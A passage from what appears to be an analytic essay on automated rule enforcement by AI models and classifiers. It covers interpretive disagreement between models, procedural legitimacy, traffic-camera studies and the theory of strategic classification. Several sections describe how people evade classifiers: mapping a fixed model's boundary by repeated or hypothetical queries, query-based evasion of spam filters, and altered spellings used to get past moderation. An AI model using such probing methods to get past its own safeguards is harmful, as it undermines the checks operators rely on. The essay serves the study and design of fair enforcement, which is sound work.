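The researchers tried two of the techniques courts use to reduce this kind of disagreement. They first told all five models to interpret a rule by the same method, for instance by reading its words narrowly or by following its broad purpose. This generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, but the methods that helped varied by rule.

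They also had software rewrite unclear rules, as an agency might clarify a statute, and tested the rewritten rules on one model, which applied twelve methods of interpretation in turn. A rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" became one to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and its average score fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The new wording doesn't look much more precise, so much of the improvement may come from how that model responds to certain phrases.

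Rewriting can also change what a rule requires. One rule said replies must "discourage and oppose" torture. It was rewritten to say they must not "promote or condone" it, and its score fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A history essay that describes torture without comment arguably breaks the old version but clearly satisfies the new one, though most of the seven people who checked the change saw no substantial shift in meaning.

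Adding detail to the rules is a more familiar remedy. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) reports an audit of 37,286 moderation decisions on r/AskReddit, a large question-and-answer forum, in which a model compared every decision with three versions of the forum's rules. Given only the rules' titles, the model rated 18.2% of the decisions ambiguous. Brief descriptions and examples reduced this to 8.8%, which was most of the improvement. The full text, with exceptions and worked cases, reduced it to 7.4%.

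A company can avoid disagreement between models by using only one. But when it replaces that model, the new one may apply the same principles differently, which would in effect change the rules even though their text is the same.

### The same case in different words

A single model may also give different answers to the same question. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which models decided legal disputes. Some models gave unstable answers to as many as half of the questions, even with identical wording and the randomness setting at zero.

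*JudgeSense* (2026) separates the effect of wording from this background variation by measuring how often a model gives the same answer when the request is repeated unchanged. Across 25 models and 880 items, rewording the request lowered agreement between answers on all four tasks, by 0.181 on one that used an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the others.

Vague criteria seem to make the problem worse. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) scores agreement on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When researchers rephrased the instructions for rating the "quality" of a dialogue, the average agreement score of five models fell by 0.64, to 0.26. For "groundedness", or whether an answer rests on its sources, it fell by only 0.20, to 0.69.

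An operator can prevent much of this by never changing the instructions. The wording of the case is harder to control, because it often comes from the person whose conduct is in question, but the evidence on its effect is more reassuring. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested how well two models could find the step at which a piece of work went wrong, before and after the reasoning at that step was paraphrased in 285 records. GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%, both within the margin of error. However, finding a mistake is a more definite task than deciding what is reasonable, and accuracy can stay level while individual verdicts change in both directions. GPT-5 still followed the law every time when Posner and Saran rewrote its instructions.

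### How an automated standard becomes an unwritten rule

Human judges develop unwritten rules too. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates chose whether to release people on a promise to return to court or require a cash bond. The standard for misdemeanour cases allowed them to require cash only on "clear and convincing evidence" of danger or a risk of flight.

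For each of the 21 magistrates, the researchers built a decision tree, a flow chart with at most five questions in a row about factors such as age, earlier warrants and pending charges. For 17 of them, the tree matched at least 85% of the magistrate's decisions.

That 85% figure overstates the trees' accuracy, because the researchers had first removed the roughly 18% of cases that no good tree could explain. With those cases restored, accuracy falls to about 70% for a typical magistrate. Magistrates refused release without cash in 82.5% of all cases, so always guessing "refuse" would also have been right most of the time, though it would never have predicted a release. When the researchers read 100 of the excluded cases, they found errors in the forms, charges in other counties, and details missing from the data, such as how violent an assault had been. So the magistrates were using some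 of the flexibility that a standard gives them.

Even so, the decision trees recovered much of each magistrate's practice from court records alone. Two similar cases got the same decision 76% of the time when one magistrate heard both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates heard them. In effect, the county had up to 21 unwritten rules, and a defendant who learned one would know little about the others.

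If one model decided every case and always gave the same answer to the same input, its verdict on every possible case would be settled before anyone acted. By Kaplow's definition, that would turn the standard into a rule, even if the model's only instruction was "be reasonable" and its operator had no idea where the boundary lay. Legal scholars call the change from standard to rule "rulification", and *Rules Against Rulification*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, considers rules that would prevent it. In courts, this change usually takes years and produces published opinions that anyone can read. A fixed model's rule is complete on the day the model goes into use, but it is unwritten and unpublished.

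This changes the odds for someone who wants to go as far as the standard allows. Under the vague standards that Calfee and Craswell analysed, the chance of liability rises gradually as a firm takes more risk. With a fixed model, the chance is 0 up to some level of risk and 1 beyond it. People who don't know that level still face uncertainty, but every verdict they see reduces it. If they see the model allow a case at 40 on a 100-point scale of risk and forbid one at 60, they know the boundary lies between the two. With enough verdicts, they can stop just short of it and do nearly as much harm as the forbidden conduct would, so Sunstein's objection to rules then applies to the standard as well. A model that answers identical questions differently, as some did in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, has a blurred boundary, which takes more verdicts to find and is riskier to approach.

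A written rule at least gives everyone the same information. An unwritten one favours people who see many verdicts, such as a firm with thousands of clients or a user who keeps testing the system. An honest person who uses the system twice a year has to guess, and may give up lawful conduct to be safe. Micro-directives would reduce this unfairness because everyone would learn whether their conduct is allowed before they act. But if people could also ask about hypothetical cases, a tax adviser could submit a thousand of them and work out exactly what the system allows without taking any risk.

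Knowing where the boundary lies is of little use when people can't change the facts a decision rests on, such as their age under the age limit for pilots, but someone writing to a chatbot can change every word. This knowledge also goes out of date when the operator replaces the model. Frequent replacement would frustrate people who study the boundary to evade the rules, but it would also disrupt the plans of people who had learned it to comply.

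## What uniform treatment does for legitimacy

Some people know exactly where a boundary lies, or how to get around it, and still stay well within it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) contrasts instrumental theories of obedience, which include Becker's model, with normative ones. Under a normative theory, people may obey a rule they consider justified or properly made even when nobody is watching. So if uniform treatment makes an authority seem fairer, it could reduce evasion without extra checks.

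### Consistency as one test of a fair procedure

Psychologists have studied fair procedures separately from fair outcomes since the 1970s. *Organizational Justice* reviews the work of Thibaut and Walker (1975), who found that people in legal disputes judge the courtroom procedure as well as the verdict. People considered a procedure fair if it gave them voice, meaning a chance to put their case and perhaps affect the result. Leventhal (1980) extended this research to decisions about who gets what. He proposed that people judge a procedure by several criteria, including consistency, freedom from bias, accuracy, ethicality (whether it fits their moral standards) and correctability (whether mistakes can be corrected).

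Automation helps most with consistency. It can also reduce bias, since a speed camera works the same way whoever is driving, although software can inherit bias from its data or designers. On accuracy, correctability and voice, it can easily do worse than an official. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that decided how much home care sick people should get. One field on the form was for foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for an amputee. The assessor could see what was wrong, but the form had no place for it, and treating every amputee's form the same way would not have helped.

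In *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, the psychologist Tom Tyler argues that deterrence is expensive and does little to secure compliance, and that authorities do better when they appeal to people's own values. His *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and the Effective Rule of Law* (2003) applies this to the police and the courts. People who think officials have treated them fairly are more likely to see those officials as legitimate, and so to accept their decisions and obey the law.

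Much of Tyler's evidence comes from surveys in which people report their opinion of the authorities and their own offences. People who think the authorities are fair also report breaking the law less. That doesn't prove that fairness causes obedience, because people who obey for other reasons may think better of the police. In these surveys, fairness includes being treated with respect and having a say as well as even-handedness, so a link between fairness and compliance doesn't show how much consistency contributes.

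### How legitimacy could reduce evasion

In the earlier example of gaming, a disguised breach had an expected cost of 30 and a gain of 50, so the threat deterred nobody who cared only about money. Guilt, *m*, adds to that cost, and the threat now works if

*c* + *p*′*F* + *m* > *b*,

which here means that *m* must exceed 20. Unlike the fine, guilt doesn't depend on the chance of detection, so a disguise that fools the software does nothing to reduce it.

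Suppose 1,000 people know the disguise, with values of *m* spread evenly between 0 and 40. The 500 with values below 20 will use it. If fairer treatment adds 10 to everyone's *m*, the range becomes 10 to 50, and the number of evaders falls to 250. Catching 100% of undisguised breaches instead of 90% would not have deterred any of the original 500. If resentment at unfair treatment instead takes 10 away from everyone's *m*, the number of evaders rises to 750, some of whom now enjoy the breach for its own sake.

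All this assumes that evasion troubles people's consciences. A factory owner who replaces a banned chemical with an equally toxic one has broken no rule and may feel no guilt. People who take what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view" use rules to judge their own conduct, not just to predict what will happen to them. Kolt suggests that if AI agents could take this view, they might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. The same is plausibly true of people. But they have to know and accept a rule's purpose to respect it, and applying the rule equally to everyone may not persuade them to accept it.

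Legitimacy also has little effect on people whose *m* is close to zero, such as someone who runs thousands of spam accounts as a business. Legitimacy is therefore more useful against widespread minor evasion than against the few determined people that designers of a weapons filter worry about.

### Camera tickets and police stops in Chicago

Some good evidence supports the claim that automation treats people more equally. *The Racial Composition of Road Users, Traffic Citations, and Police Stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) compared speed cameras with police officers in Chicago. Earlier studies had often compared stopped drivers with nearby residents, although many drivers are only passing through. This study used mobile-phone location data representing 46 million trips to estimate who was driving on each road. *Study finds racial bias in traffic stops by Chicago police* (Dean, 2024)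 reports that the study compared these estimates with nearly 650,000 police stops and more than 700,000 tickets from about 160 cameras, all from 2019.

| Type of street | Group's share of drivers | Share of camera tickets | Share of police stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the drivers are Black | 50% | 54% | About 70% |
| Half the drivers are white | 50% | About 50% | Under 20% |

By these figures, a Black driver on a street where half the drivers were Black was about 1.2 times as likely as a non-Black driver to get a camera ticket and about 2.3 times as likely to be stopped by police.

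The researchers had to measure race differently for the two kinds of enforcement. Police reports list the driver's race, but for camera tickets the researchers inferred it from the census tract where the city mailed the ticket, according to UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. They don't know why cameras ticketed Black drivers slightly more than their share of the traffic would predict. One possible reason is drivers' ages, which they didn't examine.

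A bigger difficulty is that the cameras and the officers mostly enforced different rules. *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* (Levinson, 2024) reports that more than half of Chicago's police stops in 2023 concerned number plates, registration or equipment. Levinson, who co-wrote the study, sees this as a reason to automate those checks too. Only 3% of stops were for speeding in the Chicago data used in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022). Broken tail lights and lapsed registrations may well be more common among drivers with less money, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap would remain if officers and cameras enforced the same rule.

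*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) makes a closer comparison, using the recorded speeds of 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and paid 23% to 34% more in fines. The researchers found no evidence that accidents or repeat offences explained the difference. A camera that reads only the speed and the number plate can't take the driver's race into account. In its summary of the research, the Becker Friedman Institute suggests cameras as a way to reduce selective enforcement, but warns that the findings may not extend beyond Lyft drivers or Florida.

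Cameras can still impose very unequal burdens. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that households in Chicago's majority-Black ZIP codes had received about four camera tickets each between 2015 and 2019, against fewer than two in majority-white ones. The city had spread its cameras fairly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods, but the roads were very different. In 2020, on two roads with the same 30 mph limit, one camera issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 mph over the limit and another issued five. The first was beside a steel plant on a busy four-lane road in a mostly Black area. The second was beside a park in a whiter, richer area, on a two-lane road where drivers had to steer round a pedestrian island.

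These figures are compatible with the finding that camera tickets roughly match the traffic. Xu and her co-authors compared tickets with the drivers passing the cameras, so a road where everyone is inclined to speed can produce many tickets and still match its traffic. ProPublica counted tickets per household, which shows differences between roads. A driver doing 42 mph gets the same $100 ticket on either road, and an engineer checking the system for uniformity would find nothing wrong. Someone who lives by the four-lane road could fairly object that the two drivers' cases are not alike, because the city built one of them a road that slows people down.

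The same ticket can also cost poorer drivers more. Late penalties can raise the $100 fine to $244, and research that ProPublica cites found nearly half of the tickets issued to low-income residents incurred extra charges, compared with 17% for upper-income residents.

Software can remove an officer's choice of which car to stop, but someone still has to decide where to look for speeding. Across ten American cities, Cai and colleagues found that police made between 56% and 76% of their speeding stops in areas with just 10% of the population. The time drivers spent speeding was almost unrelated to a neighbourhood's racial make-up. After adjusting for speeding, a police beat where 75% of residents were non-white had about 20% more speeding stops than one where 75% were white, although the pattern was reversed in Houston.

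### Why people may still prefer a human decision

People may not consider software fair even when it treats them equally. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) asked people to judge personnel decisions that differed only in who or what made them. In the first experiment, participants read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either managers or an algorithm had chosen the workers based on "a variety of factors". They rated the fairness of the process from 1 to 7, and two of the later experiments used a similar scale.

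| Participants | Decision | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 people recruited online | Promotions or layoffs | 4.21 | 4.92 |
| 1,654 university employees | Promotions, layoffs and pay | 3.35 | 3.52 |
| 197 students | Performance reviews | 3.87 | 4.35 |

People in the first experiment guessed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, about 7.5 against 6. They thought it gave as much weight as the managers did to countable things such as hours worked, but less to qualities such as leadership. Newman and his colleagues call this perceived reductionism, meaning that people expect software to turn them into numbers and then fail to interpret those numbers in context.

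Telling people more about the process didn't remove the gap. The students in the third row still rated the algorithm as less fair after reading a list of what the reviewer would consider, which included a video in which employees could explain their year's work. People may not feel they have a voice if only software reviews their explanation.

Among the university employees, who had the most reason to take the question seriously, the gap was only 0.17 points. Whether the process emphasised countable factors or personal qualities made a larger difference, 0.28 points, and emphasising countable factors lowered the ratings of human teams as well as algorithms. So part of what people dislike about automation is being measured, whether by a person or a machine. Newman and his co-authors found no sign that the effect varied with gender or ethnicity, though one might expect the people with most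 to fear from biased managers to welcome a machine.

Rule enforcement may provoke less of this reaction than personnel decisions do. Speed is already a number, and few drivers expect a camera to consider their personal qualities. The objection has more force when software applies a standard, for instance when it decides whether a message about violence is a threat or a joke. People may therefore accept automation most readily for precise rules, the same rules whose clear boundaries worried Sunstein.

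The stage at which a person takes part also matters. In another of the experiments, 189 people judged ways of setting bonuses. They rated a process as fairer when people led it, with or without advice from an algorithm, than when an algorithm led it, even if staff could then adjust its figures by up to 10%. Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues found a similar preference in four studies of recruitment. Automated enforcement with human review only afterwards resembles the algorithm-led process. But a reviewer who can cancel a ban has far more power than one who can change a bonus by a tenth, so appeals may improve perceived fairness more than this experiment suggests.

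Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, objects to full automation regardless of what people think of it. He imagines a red-light camera that takes fines straight from the driver's bank account, with no appeal. No individual's bias would affect the fine, but nobody would have to explain it. In his view, legitimacy requires a responsible person to give reasons in ordinary language, and automation only moves the responsibility to the people who write the code. By that standard, a driver fined by one of the 52 programs in the speeding experiment should get an explanation from the person who wrote it.

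Newman and his co-authors ran their experiments more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and described the algorithm to some participants as "a computerized decision-making tool". People who have since talked to a chatbot about their troubles may be less likely to assume that software ignores context.

None of these studies tested whether people who think an AI company enforces its rules consistently are less likely to evade them. Tyler's research concerns police and courts, the traffic studies counted stops and tickets, and the participants in the personnel experiments had no rule to evade. It is reasonable to expect some effect on AI users, but any estimate of its size would be a guess. A company could measure the effect by telling a random half of its users how consistently it enforces a rule and comparing how often each half tries to get round a block.

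### When one error reaches everyone

A fixed classifier repeats its mistakes, which does more harm when several organisations use it. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject only one good applicant in 100,000. If they use the same software, they will all reject the same people, so one good applicant in ten will be rejected by all five.

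Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman make this their main concern in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021). They think arbitrary decisions become a serious wrong when the same system, or several systems built on the same data, shuts a person out of a wide range of opportunities. In their view, one company's arbitrary decision usually isn't a serious wrong, since the person can try elsewhere. Kolt expects AI agents to make such broad exclusion more likely, because developers will probably build most of them on a handful of models. Agents that seem unrelated would then share the same quirks.

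Small errors can also add up. Morse (2019), in *Government-to-Robot Enforcement*, gives the example of timekeeping software that deducts two 15-minute breaks a day from workers who work through them. At $10 an hour over 200 days, each worker loses $1,000 a year. Across 10 million workers, the loss is $10 billion. A worker who sues might recover a few thousand dollars, but the software would go on underpaying everybody else.

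But an error with one source is also easier to correct. Morse considers letting the government sue the maker of the software and claim damages for every affected worker at once. The maker would then have a strong reason to get the law right, or would have to charge more for software that takes legal risks. She offers this as a thought experiment and notes its drawbacks. Workers would lose control of their own claims, and the suits wouldn't reach employers who didn't use such software. A company can also correct its own error, as Anthropic did when it retrained its biology filter, which takes much less time than retraining thousands of officials would.

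This reply depends on somebody noticing the error and having a reason to fix it. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over some twenty years because of flawed software, as *When is automated decision making legitimate?* recounts. Uniformity can make such errors harder to spot. When two magistrates in Harris County treated similar defendants differently, a lawyer could ask which of them was right. A program that makes the same mistake every time provides no such contrast, and its consistency may even look like reliability. Outsiders then need another way to find mistakes, such as manual checks on a sample of decisions or published figures on how often appeals succeed for each type of case.

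Adding some randomness to the verdicts would also stop the same people from losing every time, though people may not think it fair to decide their cases by chance.

### If every breach led to a penalty

Authorities have never had enough staff to punish every breach, and people have come to rely on that. The programmers who didn't want to drive under their own speeding software may have relied on it too. Kolt considers what would happen if AI agents made "perfect enforcement" possible, with authorities detecting and penalising even the smallest offence. He fears it would crush civil disobedience, for example if agents policed everything people said online. It could also block lawful reform, because people challenging a law might face penalties before any court had heard them.

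Near-complete enforcement also makes existing penalties much heavier in practice. A fine of 200 with a 5% chance of detection costs an offender 10 on average. If software raises the chance to 90%, the average cost becomes 180, eighteen times as much, even though no legislator voted for the increase. Lawmakers could prevent this by lowering the fine when they automate detection, but they would have to remember to do so, and some would be reluctant to lose the revenue.

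But weak enforcement also has victims. Morse mentions people who pay higher taxes because others avoid theirs, and people who breathe air that someone else has illegally polluted. Weak enforcement protects polluters as well as conscientious protesters, and the polluters can probably afford better lawyers.

Patchy enforcement can help a bad law survive. If the police apply it only to people without influence, others have little reason to push for its repeal. President Ulysses S. Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that strict enforcement was the most effective way to get bad laws repealed. Edward Lawson's challenge to California's identification law gives this some support, since it came after police had stopped him repeatedly. The law would probably have fallen sooner if the police had stopped every Californian out for a walk.

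That argument holds only where courts take complaints seriously or voters can remove the government. Where critics have neither option, enforcing every rule against them would leave hardly anyone free to complain, and Kolt's fear seems justified. AI companies have much less power over their users than states have over citizens, and a user who dislikes one company's rules can criticise them publicly or switch to a competitor. Switching will help less if the competitors rely on the same filter. The case for slack in enforcement also depends on the rule. Societies have often learned from people who broke laws on speech or assembly, but hardly anyone wants people to test a ban on building biological weapons by breaking it.

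## How people game a fixed classifier

Some people will try to pass a classifier's test without doing what the rule is meant to make them do. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) argue that machines are easier to game systematically than officials because they are more rigid and consistent. A disguise that gets past a fixed classifier once will work every time for anyone who copies it, whereas an excuse that works on one magistrate in Harris County may fail on the next.

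### From spam filters to a general theory

The theory of how people game classifiers began with spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described it as a game in which both sides face trade-offs. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost 1 point for each word added or replaced, so changing more than about 20 words in a message wasn't worthwhile. The simulation used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list.

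| Filter and spammer | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no gaming | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, spammer adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that expects added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, spammer uses synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Filter that expects synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter scored messages by their words, and it missed every spam message once the spammer could add innocent-looking words. The improved filter estimated how likely each innocent-looking message was to be spam that someone had altered with as little effort as possible. It did so well partly because the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the filter's designers had assumed.

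Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the spammer knew how the filter worked. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped this assumption and let a simulated spammer learn by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. In 16% to 28% of runs, depending on the type of filter, the search couldn't start. In most of the others, it found a disguise that changed the message at most 17% more than the smallest change that would have worked. It typically needed between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, which is a lot for one person but much less so for a business that sends millions. So keeping a classifier secret doesn't necessarily stop people from gaming it.

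In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) extended the idea to people who aren't criminals. Studies have found that children from homes with many books do better at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. Parents who knew this could buy books nobody reads to improve their child's chances of admission.

In their model, the enforcer moves first by publishing a classifier, *f*, and has to stick to it. Economists call this commitment. Each person starts with some features, *x*, and can change them to *z* at a cost of *c*(*x*, *z*). If *f* gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the person chooses the *z* that maximises

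*f*(*z*) − *c*(*x*, *z*).

Someone who already passes changes nothing. Anyone else finds the easiest change that would let them pass, and makes it if passing is worth more to them than the effort. The enforcer can predict these changes, and tries to choose the *f* that gives the most people the verdict they deserve based on their original features.

How hard it is to find a good classifier when people game it depends on what their changes cost. When the cost is just a price, such as that of 50 more books, a fast method from Hardt and colleagues comes close to the best possible classifier. With more complicated costs, even getting close can be computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, if a standard conjecture holds, there is no fast way to find even a classifier that small adjustments can't improve. An enforcer can still do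 better by accounting for gaming than by ignoring it. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the method of Hardt and colleagues beat a standard classifier when there was only a little gaming, and when the researchers' cost estimates were wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose an online marketplace gives sellers a reliability score between 0 and 1 and wants to admit everyone whose honest score is at least 0.7. Admission is worth 1 to a seller. Faking a higher score, for instance by buying good reviews, costs 5 per unit, so raising a score by 0.1 costs 0.5.

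No seller will pay more than 1 to pass, so the most anyone will add to their score is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. If the marketplace publishes a threshold of 0.7, everyone from 0.5 up will pass (assuming that those who would just break even go ahead). The marketplace can prevent this by raising the threshold to 0.9, so that only sellers from 0.7 up will pass, exactly the ones it wanted to admit.

The table shows what happens with 1,000 sellers whose honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

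| Threshold | Sellers who pass | Undeserving sellers who pass | Spent by undeserving sellers | Spent by deserving sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 500 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Sellers spend a total of 100 on faking in every row, but the threshold determines which sellers spend it. At 0.7, all the spending comes from sellers who don't deserve to pass. Raising the threshold to 0.9 shifts it all to deserving sellers between 0.7 and 0.9, who have to inflate their scores to get what they were already entitled to. A seller at exactly 0.7 then spends the full value of passing and gains nothing.

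Setting the higher threshold also assumes that everyone who would profit from gaming the classifier does so. A seller with an honest score of 0.8 who thinks buying reviews is wrong, or doesn't know that others do it, will fail. If only half of those who would profit buy reviews, the 0.7 threshold wrongly admits 100 people and the 0.9 threshold wrongly rejects 100. If fewer than half do, the lower threshold is more accurate. The assumption matters because *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) reports that recent evidence suggests people's manipulation differs substantially from what the theory calls rational.

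Sometimes no threshold works. If faking cost only 2 per unit, sellers could raise their scores by up to 0.5, and the marketplace would need a threshold of 1.2 on a scale that stops at 1. Even a threshold of 1 would admit every seller whose real score is at least 0.5, so the marketplace would have to measure something harder to fake.

### What gaming costs honest people

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the cost to people who deserve to pass the social burden. It is the average, over all of those people, of the smallest amount each would have to spend to pass:

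*B*(*f*) = E[min *c*(*x*, *z*) over all *z* with *f*(*z*) = 1 | the person deserves to pass].

In the marketplace, the burden is 0 at a threshold of 0.7, about 0.08 at 0.8 and 0.33 at 0.9. Milli and colleagues prove that whenever a better score is harder to reach than a worse one, an enforcer who raises the threshold to gain accuracy against gaming also increases the burden on honest people.

Milli and colleagues conclude that an enforcer should often choose a threshold somewhere between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate. In the marketplace example, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 keeps out 100 cheats and costs honest sellers 25, while raising it again to 0.9 keeps out another 100 but costs honest sellers 75 more. An aid agency faces a similar tradeoff after a disaster, because false claims waste its money but a demanding test of need would hurt the people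 it wants to help. Milli and colleagues also suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it gradually, since people need time to learn how to game a new classifier.

The safety margin on Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter works much like the higher threshold. People whose harmless requests fall inside the margin are like the sellers between 0.7 and 0.9, and they usually get an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic could reasonably accept a larger burden on harmless users than a marketplace should, because one successful attack may do far more harm than one bad seller.

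The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose one group of sellers has less money or fewer contacts, so raising a score costs them 10 per unit instead of 5. With the threshold at 0.9, their burden is 0.67, twice that of the other group. They can't afford to add more than 0.1, so those with honest scores between 0.7 and 0.8 give up. These are a third of the group's deserving sellers, and they are as reliable as some sellers the same threshold admits.

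Even if raising a score is equally hard for everyone, one group may start further below the threshold. A recruiter who judges applicants' carefulness by counting grammatical errors will underrate careful people writing in a second language. Milli and colleagues found such a gap in 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white ones, so a lender that raised its threshold to guard against gaming would widen the difference in burden between the two groups. The researchers used real scores but had to assume how hard it is to raise one, so their results show the direction of the effect but not its size.

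### When a response is an improvement

In the models so far, every change in a score is fake, but people also respond to a test by becoming better at what it measures. Bambauer and Zarsky use the example of an insurer that estimates health from food purchases and a fitness tracker. Customers who start exercising and eating vegetables improve both the estimate and their health. They are gaming the estimate only if they improve it without improving their health, for example by buying carrots they don't eat and strapping the tracker to the dog.

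An enforcer wants to encourage the first response and discourage the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when this is possible. They imagine a teacher who sees a student's test and homework marks but not how the student earned them. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 marks to each, an hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework alone.

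If only the test counts, the student will cheat, because cheating raises the test mark faster than studying does. If the teacher gives both marks equal weight, the student will study, because studying raises both marks at once. An hour of study then adds 4 points in total, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 3. Matching an hour of study would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all.

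That comparison shows in general whether a grading scheme can get the student to study. If cheating and copying each added 5 marks an hour, the student could match the marks from an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, then use the remaining 12 minutes to raise the marks further. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks would then persuade the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such scheme can produce the effort the teacher wants, a simple weighted sum of the marks can too.

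An enforcer should look for several proxies that honest conduct improves all at once but cheats have to fake one by one. A restaurant can pay for good reviews and pay people to visit, but better food brings in both. Likewise, a camera system that times cars over several kilometres is harder to game than one that measures speed at a single point, because the easiest way to pass is to drive more slowly or stop along the way.

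A classifier that people cannot influence would end gaming, but it would also give them no reason to improve. A poorly chosen proxy can even cause over-deterrence by discouraging useful conduct. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks on software that estimates the risk to children in a family partly from its use of public services. Parents who know this may avoid food aid they need.

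To find the right proxies, the enforcer must also know what causes what. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adds these causal links to the model and finds that computing a classifier that rewards the right effort can be hard even when everyone has full information.

### How Instagram users responded to blocked tags

Instagram blocked searches for some tags used by communities that promote eating disorders, and put warnings on others. *#thyghgapp* (2016) analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to altered spellings of the moderated tags, and that these spellings became more complex over time. A follow-up study of more than two million posts, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), also found that such spellings became more common. Instagram's filter applied the same test to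 every user, but it checked for particular strings of letters, which users could change with almost no effort.

Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that posts with the altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts in the wider community. This comparison doesn't prove the full headline's claim that banning words makes the problem worse, because the most distressed people may have been the most determined to find one another and might have posted the same things under the original tags. The researchers suggested keeping the tags searchable and showing links to sources of help, which would give users less reason to disguise the tags.

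Disguise does have a drawback when the message is for other people. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) models a writer who alters words to avoid moderation. The more the writer alters them, the harder the message is for a classifier to recognise, but the fewer readers understand it. In the earlier notation, *c*(*x*, *z*) is the lost audience. This limits anyone who wants to reach the public, such as a spammer or a propagandist, much more than a small group whose members can agree on a code in advance.

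Honest people sometimes have to game the system too, just to get the treatment they already deserve, as the honest sellers who had to buy reviews did. TikTok users have written "leg booty" for "LGBT" to get around automated moderation, an example that *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) takes from earlier research. Most of them presumably had nothing forbidden to say but feared that the system would flag their posts by mistake.

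### Moves and countermoves

Bambauer and Zarsky sort gaming into four kinds: avoiding the test, changing behaviour to affect what it measures, giving it false information, and flooding it with misleading data. They illustrate several of these with guidelines for American police on spotting drug couriers on motorways. Officers were to look for a key ring with a single key, fast-food bags and an air freshener. A drug ring that learns the list can use other roads or keep its cars tidy. It could also pay a petrol station to give every driver a free air freshener, so that having one no longer distinguishes couriers from other drivers.

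People are more likely to game a classifier when they have more to lose. An innocent driver risks a short delay and has little reason to study police guidelines, while a courier risks prison. As couriers learn to avoid the signs police look for, a growing share of the drivers police stop are innocent. The guilty drivers police still catch tend to be amateurs, because large organisations have the resources to work out the rules.

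Some people also refuse to game on principle. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that these people subsidise those who do, for example by paying more tax because others exploit loopholes. Legitimacy can worsen this, since the people who most respect an authority may be the least willing to game its tests. However, Bambauer and Zarsky don't regard all gaming as bad, because it gives people some control over how others judge them and can be a form of protest. When police were rumoured to be using Facebook to identify protesters at Standing Rock in North Dakota, more than a million people falsely checked in there to make the data useless.

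The enforcer can respond to gaming in three ways, each of which burdens someone. It can collect more data, which costs money and reduces privacy. It can disclose less about how the classifier works, which leaves honest people less certain too. Or it can rely on features that are hard to change, such as a person's postcode or occupation, but this shifts mistakes onto people in poor areas and low-paid jobs. Similarly, police who put a checkpoint on a bridge that couriers can't avoid will also keep stopping the people who live beside it.

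### What retraining costs in predictability

The remaining defence is to change the classifier often. Operators already retrain machine-learning systems to keep up with new data, so Bambauer and Zarsky expect this to become standard. Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether what a spammer learns about a filter today would still be useful tomorrow.

Whether it is worth learning to game a classifier depends largely on how many times a person can use the knowledge before the classifier changes. If learning to game one version costs $100 and each evasion then brings a net gain of $0.50, the person comes out ahead only after more than 200 evasions.

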